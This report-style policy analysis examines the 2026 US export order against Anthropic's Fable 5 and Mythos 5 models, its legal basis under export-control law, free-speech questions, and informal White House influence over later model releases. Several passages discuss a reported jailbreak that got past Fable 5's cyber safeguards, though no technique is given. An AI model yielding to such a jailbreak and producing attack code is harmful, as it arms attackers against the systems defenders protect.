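- how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the scale's first two criteria. Officials who believe the bypass unlocked the model's full cyber abilities would score it high on both. The scale shows which measurements would resolve this disagreement.

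One could also argue that Anthropic brought the order on itself, because it had spent two months warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Anthropic's warnings justify caution about the underlying model, but it claimed that Fable 5's safeguards had removed most of the danger, and only tests of the safeguards can show whether that was true.

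Others suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Dean Ball, a former White House official, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. No public document establishes the motive. The dispute may have made officials quicker to suspect the worst, but Amazon's report gave them a real event to react to.

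### What the government kept to itself

Lutnick named the danger in his letter but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. The government has not published a technical evaluation of the bypass, the findings of the companies that called, or its criteria for lifting the order.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for most of this information in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked twelve questions, including what facts pointed to use by foreign military intelligence, who had done the testing, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether the department had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before it acted.

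Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official answer in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reports. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order, and said none had to.

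Kessler's testimony does not explain the timing of the evaluation. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so any new tests of Amazon's finding took about a day. CAISI may have relied on its earlier work with Fable 5, but the government had apparently found no reason in that work to object to the launch. The known dates fit a quick decision based on a first report better than they fit a completed technical assessment.

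The fear of foreign military use is partly plausible, because an intelligence service could have used intermediaries to get around Anthropic's block on users in hostile countries, as the Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly did. But it remains unproven that the service would have gained anything from the Fable 5 jailbreak. The Washington Examiner relays a Semafor report that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. No public evidence supports this suspicion, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not explain how the group got access to Mythos 5, which was open only to selected organizations.

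Officials gave three reasons for the order, and each implied a different condition for lifting it. Better safeguards would address the jailbreak, time for repairs would address the weaknesses in government systems, and stricter vetting of partners would address the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. The new classifier fits the first reason, and the June 26 list fits the third. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic said on June 30 that the government's systems were now secure.

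### Customers and foreign staff

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access after three days. Most could switch to Opus 4.8, so their loss was limited to the newest model and whatever they had started to build on it. Subscribers also lost most of an introductory offer, under which Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in their plans at no extra cost until June 22. When the model returned, subscribers could use it for one week, for up to half of their usage limits, before they had to pay for credits.

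The returning model was also somewhat less useful for ordinary coding and debugging, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would reduce these errors over the following weeks.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt gave defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The signers included Anthropic customers and partners, who had an interest in the outcome, but the order also interrupted their work. It is unknown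 how many flaws went unpatched because of the order.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI. If Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans, employers with foreign engineers would have had to split their teams by citizenship or stop using the models. Gloster warned that a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" and push people toward less transparent workarounds. Employers avoided that choice in June because Anthropic shut the models down completely, but they could face it under a similar order if developers become able to verify nationality.

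The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had helped build. The ban lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. Anthropic declined to tell Reuters whether its foreign-born leaders still had access, and it has not said publicly which projects stopped.

The order applied only to Anthropic, but researchers at other American laboratories could see that a similar letter would bar them from their own work. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would go back to China. No figures show that they did, and an 18-day restriction is a weak reason to move a career and a family. A researcher deciding whether to accept an American job offer has more reason to consider the order, because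 Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic's investors face the same uncertainty. The company filed confidentially for an initial public offering shortly before the order. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies must list such risks in a prospectus even if they are unlikely, so the warning does not show how much the June shutdown cost.

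## The legal powers behind the restrictions and their limits

Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and could use it to do so again. Unlike earlier export-control laws, the Act has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce had long used these powers on chips, software and technical know-how, but Greenberg Traurig knows of no case before June 2026 in which the government used them on a particular frontier model. Whether the law allows such restrictions depends mainly on whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as exporting it.

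### How export control works

The Act applies to "items", which can be goods, software or technology. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". A company exports an item by sending it out of the United States "in any manner". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments.

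Commerce usually controls an item by adding it to a public list that shows which exports need a license. It can also require a license for an unlisted item because of who might use it. To act quickly, it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which the Act authorizes as a "specific notice". Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters covered particular customers in China, and broader public restrictions often followed. The letter to Anthropic took the same form but applied to every foreign person in the world.

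The penalties help explain why Anthropic complied within hours. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If every prompt from a foreign user counted as a separate export, one evening of normal service could have produced millions of violations. The Act also forbids helping or permitting someone else's violation, so an American customer could have been liable if its foreign engineers accessed the models through a company tool.

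### The two provisions in the June letter

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence and the Act's section on emerging technology.

The letter relied on section 744.22, specifically paragraph (b), according to Cyber Security News. BIS published the section as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" when there is "an unacceptable risk" that a military intelligence service will get the item. The rule covers the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Reviewers apply a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little hope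 of getting a license for each foreign customer.

The Harvard Law Review essay calls this rule an odd choice because it concerns a few intelligence services, while the order shut out every foreigner. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In the government's defense, an intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name. The rule covers diversion through other people and applies to the listed countries' services "wherever located", so an account in Lisbon could be a front. If Anthropic could not tell which accounts were fronts, only a broad order would keep them all out. That defense is much weaker for foreign users Anthropic could identify, such as its own employees. UK AISI also lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*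 (2026).

The military-intelligence rule is useful to the government because it covers any item under BIS's jurisdiction, even one not on the control list. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. The rule does not require a classification, so it could apply even if Legion was right, but it does require an export.

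The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology. It applies only to technology that the government has identified as essential to national security, through a process involving several departments and public comment. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions no such identification for frontier models. The government's best reply is that the section lists informing a company as an example of an interim control, and that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for a long public process. But the text puts identification before controls, so the military-intelligence rule is the safer legal basis.

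Critics could also object that other departments did not review the order. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters, S&P Global reports. Under the Act, the commerce secretary must consult those departments when carrying out the export-control powers, including the power to notify single companies. Kessler's view is defensible if this duty applies to setting up the notification process and not to each letter, a reading that the Act's phrase "processes to inform persons" allows.

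### Whether a model's answer is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix a faulty program. Servers in the United States run the model and send back text and code, but the weights never leave the servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might treat as the export: the weights, the content of the answers, and access to the running model.

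The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly, but not the programmer in Toronto, who never receives them. The Harvard Law Review essay also concludes that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The government's legal case was therefore strongest for restricting some of the employees Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

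The weakest theory is that mere access to a model counts as a release of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a person who briefly sees an item does not necessarily receive the technology in it, and that potential access is not a release. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run. Buyers of ordinary programs receive the object code, but users of Fable 5 do not receive even that. If access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign users inside the United States.

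In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein cites the bill as further evidence that existing law does not cover such use, since the bill would otherwise be unnecessary. But legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt.

One argument for the government's position, made by the export lawyer Loveless in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible technology. Officials could add that distillation lets users extract some of a model's abilities through its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because American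 agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled models on an industrial scale. Distillation could justify treating millions of systematic queries as a transfer of technology, but it does not justify treating every prompt that way, because a programmer who asks for one bug fix extracts almost nothing.

Some of a model's answers may themselves be exports. If Fable 5 wrote attack code for a foreign customer, that information would leave the country, and Rozenshtein thinks it could count as technology for developing or using controlled cyber tools. This theory supports blocking answers like that, but not harmless ones. To ban every foreign user on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably stop dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute. Lutnick also named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention their outputs.

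Commerce may have had a more suitable power under the Act, which also lets the government control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export anything. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added this power to BIS's rules. The government could use it to restrict running a model for such a service without having to decide whether technology had crossed a border. But the power covers only help for those services, so it could hardly justify cutting off ordinary foreign users, such as a programmer in Toronto.

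The Treasury's sanctions power covers services more clearly, and its Russia sanctions already apply to some cloud-based ones. This power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an even weaker basis for the order. The most relevant existing emergency, on foreign threats to American information technology, was declared to deal with imports, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

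### Published software and the 2025 rule on weights

Section 734.7 of the export control regulations excludes software that a company has already published, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion. The argument looks weak at first, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and kept the weights secret. But to show that Anthropic exported the model, the government has to treat a foreigner's use of it as a release. By that reasoning, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, and the exclusion might apply. The government could answer that software is published only if people are free to pass it on, whereas Anthropic tries to stop its customers from copying the model.

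The exclusion matters most for open-weight models. Once a company posts the weights for anyone to download, export law no longer covers them, so a letter like Anthropic's would have no effect. It is less clear whether Commerce could order an American company not to post weights it was about to release. Such an order would directly forbid publication and so raise a more serious free-speech problem than the June order did.

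The Biden administration had tried to control closed weights by public regulation. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Reddie explains that it left out open-weight models because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Reddie says BIS does not currently enforce the weights entry.

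The rule would not clearly have covered Anthropic's foreign customers even if it had still been in force in June 2026, because they never receive the weights. But companies could at least see which models it covered and plan for it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that one-off enforcement decisions can accumulate until they act like a rule that nobody has proposed or opened for comment.

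### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that the license requirement kept him from publishing his code or presenting it at conferences. He called it a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code was speech, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

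These victories were narrow, as Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D*. In Bernstein's case, the appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers use to communicate with each other, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent. Model weights are more like object code, because they are billions of numbers used by a computer, and nobody can read them as an argument. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The encryption cases would therefore help a researcher who wants to publish a training method more than they would help a company that sells access to a secret model.

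Users may have a stronger free-speech claim than developers. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, argues that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener, so controlling its use restricts expression. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Byrne in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that courts would accept this, because the government already regulates many things that are just as much speech. He also predicts that if courts did protect all use of a model, officials would restrict training instead. A claim would also depend on who brought it. Foreigners living in the United States have free-speech rights, but those abroad generally do not. The June order did not formally forbid Americans to use the models.

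The government's strongest defense is that it restricted a tool because of what the tool can do, not because of any idea it expresses. Since Bernstein's case, courts have considered how functional software is when deciding how far to protect it. Even if providing a model is speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedures. That helps Congress more than Commerce, because courts that allow licensing of speech usually want clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge, and Lutnick's letter set no end date.

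Whether or not its model is speech, a company could also claim that officials imposed a control to punish it for its views. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models. Courts have split over the Pentagon's separate decision to blacklist Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons for another, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. In a case over the export order, officials would cite Amazon's report of the jailbreak as a reason unrelated to Anthropic's views.

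IEEPA also prevents the president from banning exports of "informational materials", such as books and films. Sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4) of the Export Control Reform Act carry this limit over to export-control law, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as absent there. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The government's best reply is that the Treasury applies the exemption to material that already exists, whereas a model generates its answer only after the customer asks.

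### Limits in the Act and the major questions doctrine

The Export Control Reform Act also allows officials to impose controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. Congress required the system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and added that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad. Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could write the same exploit as Fable 5 is directly relevant to that last point.

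Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control. The government can base restrictions on how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it can treat a dangerous capability as sufficient grounds even if it is available elsewhere. The Act's policy on foreign availability favors the first theory, but the military-intelligence rule does not require officials to compare a model with competing models. The government can also argue that the policy statement sets broad aims for officials to balance, and that the capability could spread while they wait for proof of added danger.

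A different objection is that Congress never gave Commerce power over AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think this doctrine and other rules of administrative law mean that an agency could not run an approval system for AI models unless Congress passed a new law. The Supreme Court has also limited the president's use of IEEPA, a broad security statute. In Learning Resources v. Trump, decided on February 20, 2026, it held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports.

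The government has a better case for the June order than it had for the tariffs. The Export Control Reform Act explicitly authorizes it to control exports of software and technology and to issue notices to single companies. An 18-day restriction on two models is also much smaller than tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Officials could add that Congress deliberately gives the president wide discretion in matters of national security.

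Those answers would be less convincing if Commerce used such letters to make developers accept review. According to S&P Global, Kessler testified in July that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer does not follow the path in Executive Order 14409, and that developers now know this. If developers must submit to review or risk an export order, Commerce is in effect licensing an industry under a law that does not mention AI, even though section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. A court would then have more reason to ask whether Congress had approved such a system.

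### Why no court has ruled

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 4821 of the export-control law exempts Commerce from that act's main provisions on rulemaking and court review. Commerce therefore does not have to invite public comments before it acts, and a judge cannot set aside an order just because officials weighed the evidence badly. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave Commerce. So a court could decide whether access to a model is an export, but it would probably not decide how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was.

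The government can defend these limits by arguing that judges are poorly placed to second-guess classified intelligence, and that a foreign intelligence service could exploit weeks of litigation. These are good reasons to let an order take effect at once, but weaker reasons to prevent a full review later, because judges can examine classified evidence in private.

The export-control law guarantees a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil fine, but to get that hearing Anthropic would first have had to defy the order and risk criminal charges.

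Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, has some Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on June 23, claiming that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence and that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. When The Next Web asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

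Legion dropped the case after foreign users regained access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge had ruled on its arguments. Other challengers could also fail to get a ruling, since courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone. Courts make an exception for brief government actions that are likely to happen again, and a company could try to use that exception because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Frontier developers have the most at stake, but they have reason not to sue because they need officials' cooperation for their next release.

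## How the White House came to influence launches and the choice of early users

As far as is publicly known, the Commerce Department has used export controls on particular frontier models only once, in the June 12 order. In the other 2026 cases, officials asked a company to delay or narrow a release, and the company agreed. Officials need no statute to make such a request, and courts have no order to strike down. Requests also leave few public documents, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials and the companies that received the requests.

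### The blocked expansion of Project Glasswing

In April Anthropic planned to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 companies beyond the roughly 50 organizations that already had it. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on April 29, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web reported that an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg.

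The officials cited security and computing power. The reports do not explain the security concern, but each new organization with access adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that an outsider could steal. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing capacity, but that it would take time to become available. Anthropic denied that it was short of capacity and told Axios that it was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in".

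None of these reports cites a law as the basis for the objection, and Executive Order 14409 did not yet exist. Anthropic could in principle have gone ahead, but it had a lot to lose because it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Axios reported that the White House was considering an executive action that might offer a way out of that dispute.

The refusal lasted about five weeks, until June 2, when Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations, twice as many as the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic wrote that it had decided this after several weeks of work with the US government, the security industry and its partners, and that each new organization would have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has explained why officials changed their minds.

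The two sides may also have understood the agreement differently. If the Washington Post's account of about 50 unapproved additions is right, some officials thought the list needed their approval, although no published policy yet gave them a role in choosing users.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month before the launch. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. ONCD and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its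 launch. The April dispute concerned a model already in use.

A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself.

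The limit also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, which is harder to explain. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, a model already on the market. Officials have not given a reason for testing Terra and Luna, but they may have had one, since all three versions did better on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason.

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had planned an "open access launch" and was limiting it at the government's request. It is less clear who chose the companies. OpenAI's announcement describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and that OpenAI had thought it might need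 to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI proposed the names and officials could object to them. Nobody has reported that officials rejected a name.

OpenAI openly objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including security teams and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the broad release longer.

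During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced a launch date that night. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" that had led to "many changes" and called the government's technical abilities impressive. He did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra two weeks made the model safer.

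A White House official objected to the words "green light" and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct, but officials had asked OpenAI to wait, and it launched only after they finished testing. For a company in that position, hearing that officials have no more concerns has the same effect as getting permission.

### The July reports about who chooses early users

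On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to dictate which organizations could use new frontier models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a republished copy). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its similar cybersecurity program. One of CNBC's sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. A source also said that GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week, would put the White House in charge of which companies got access.

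*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presents government approval as an established requirement, but the article relays CNBC's report, so it is not independent confirmation. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that companies take part in tests voluntarily, and that companies alone decide the "timing and scope of releases."

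The denial only partly contradicts CNBC's sources. Executive Order 14409 already provided for the developer and the government to select trusted partners together, so officials had no need to hide their role. It remains unclear who decides when the two disagree. If "scope" includes the choice of users, the official's statement implies that the company decides, whereas CNBC's source said that the government does. The claim about GOLD EAGLE goes further than the order, which does not mention a role for the clearinghouse in choosing users.

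The companies still run the programs through which customers get access, though officials may be approving the members privately. CNBC also wrote that the future of Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt, but OpenAI was still using Daybreak in September, and Anthropic has since opened its own verification programs.

It is also hard to tell who counts as a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports that people outside the administration are confused about it.

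### Later limited releases

OpenAI began its September 3 release of GPT-6 Astra with a limited set of organizations, including members of Daybreak, and promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had submitted the model for government review under the August framework. The known reasons for the limits are the company's own. OpenAI cited the model's cyber abilities and the need to add computing capacity for a very large model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that OpenAI had itself slowed the release earlier, after finding that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

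OpenAI also set lasting limits on what different customers can do with Astra. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Approved Daybreak customers can use the model for common defensive work but not to develop exploits, and only certain partners get its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI has not said whether officials helped choose those partners.

OpenAI publicly criticized the government's request in June, so its silence in September is some evidence that officials did not ask for a limit on Astra. The evidence is weak because the company was by then working under a framework whose terms were secret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the review "a very good partnership" but would not describe it, saying he did not want to misstate how it worked.

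The evidence for government influence is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, went on general sale immediately. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organizations in its trusted-access programs. The technology site tbreak reports that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

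Anthropic had its own reasons to restrict a model with looser cyber safeguards, and had vetted Mythos users since April, but neither fact explains why it started with American organizations only. In June it had welcomed Glasswing partners from more than 15 countries, and the export controls were no longer in force. Anthropic's talks with officials about foreign partners suggest that the government wanted at least the restriction to American organizations. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports a White House request that month to withhold models from British testers, which also suggests this. No published request or order confirms that the government wanted the restriction.

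By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was presenting the limit on access as its own policy. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organizations can use the model because its skill in cybersecurity and biology could be used for both good and harm. Security teams and life scientists can apply through two verification programs. The page mentions neither a government request for this version nor a rule that users must be American. On this evidence, the limit was the company's choice, though it is unknown whether officials see or approve the list of users.

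Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on October 28. It is unclear whether Google or the government wanted that limit. Google had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, and it commented on the draft framework in the summer, so officials had opportunities to ask for a limited release, though this does not show that they did.

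### Is this licensing in all but name?

When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Dean Ball, a former White House official, argued that its voluntary testing program was really an involuntary licensing system. He repeated the argument on June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. He wrote that the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 had since proved him right.

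The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the same charge. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one, because the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when it can go on sale. It says OpenAI certainly "took note" of the June 12 order before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6.

Critics with different politics agree, so it is less likely that either side is simply being partisan. But their agreement adds little evidence, because they rely mostly on the same two events.

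The administration says companies and officials are cooperating by choice, and several facts support this. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the June 12 order, so fear of that order can't explain why OpenAI started doing so. Altman and Brockman both praised the government's work. Companies also have their own reason to take part, because government testers may find a weakness before criminals do. Not everyone in the industry objected. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that government involvement was "super important" if it balanced safety with broad access.

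Companies can cooperate willingly and still be under pressure. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the leading developers recognized in May that they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". At the time, the White House cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before any level of government used them. A company's praise for officials is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse, because it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

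A better test is what happens to a developer that refuses. According to officials, whose account is disputed, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 on June 12 and an export order followed within hours. If that is true, it would give other developers reason to fear similar treatment if they refused. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the order at the time as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other companies. In July the head of BIS told Congress that his agency could restrict a model whose developer did not follow the path in the executive order. Since then, no developer is known to have launched a model against officials' wishes, so nobody knows whether the government would carry out the threat.

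GPT-5.6 therefore fits the description of a license well, because OpenAI wanted to launch but held back at officials' request until they were satisfied. The later releases fit less well. Fable 5.1 went on general sale at once, OpenAI says it delayed Astra for its own reasons, and no request to hold back a general release has become public since July. Officials may have approved those launches privately, or may simply have tested the models and raised no objection. A published account of how a review ends would show which happened.

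Ball also complains that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval. He thinks even the administration did not know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If he is right, developers face the delays of a licensing system without its usual protections, such as requirements they can read and a way to challenge a refusal. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

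Officials can reply that they had to act before anyone could write proper rules. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI had a model with some of the same abilities by June. A request can also end faster than a regulation, and the one on GPT-5.6 ended in under two weeks. This is a good defense of the first few cases, but it became weaker in August, when the administration had finished a framework and could have published its requirements. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

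Requests also spread power in ways that are hard to see. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios in May that when the government regulates by contract, the agency negotiating the contract in effect sets policy for the whole administration. She was discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the point applies at least as well to informal requests, which may lack the written, court-enforceable terms of a contract.

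### Favoritism and the choice of users

Early access can be worth a lot of money. A security company that gets a new model two months before its competitors can find more flaws for its clients and advertise the results. A bank with early access can repair its systems while a rival's remain exposed. Whoever chooses the early users can therefore reward friends and punish critics without spending public money.

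The Center for American Progress is most worried about political favoritism. In one of its hypothetical cases, the president holds back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which he or his family has invested. It also imagines officials secretly demanding changes to what a model will say as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that the danger is real by citing the administration's record of targeting opponents.

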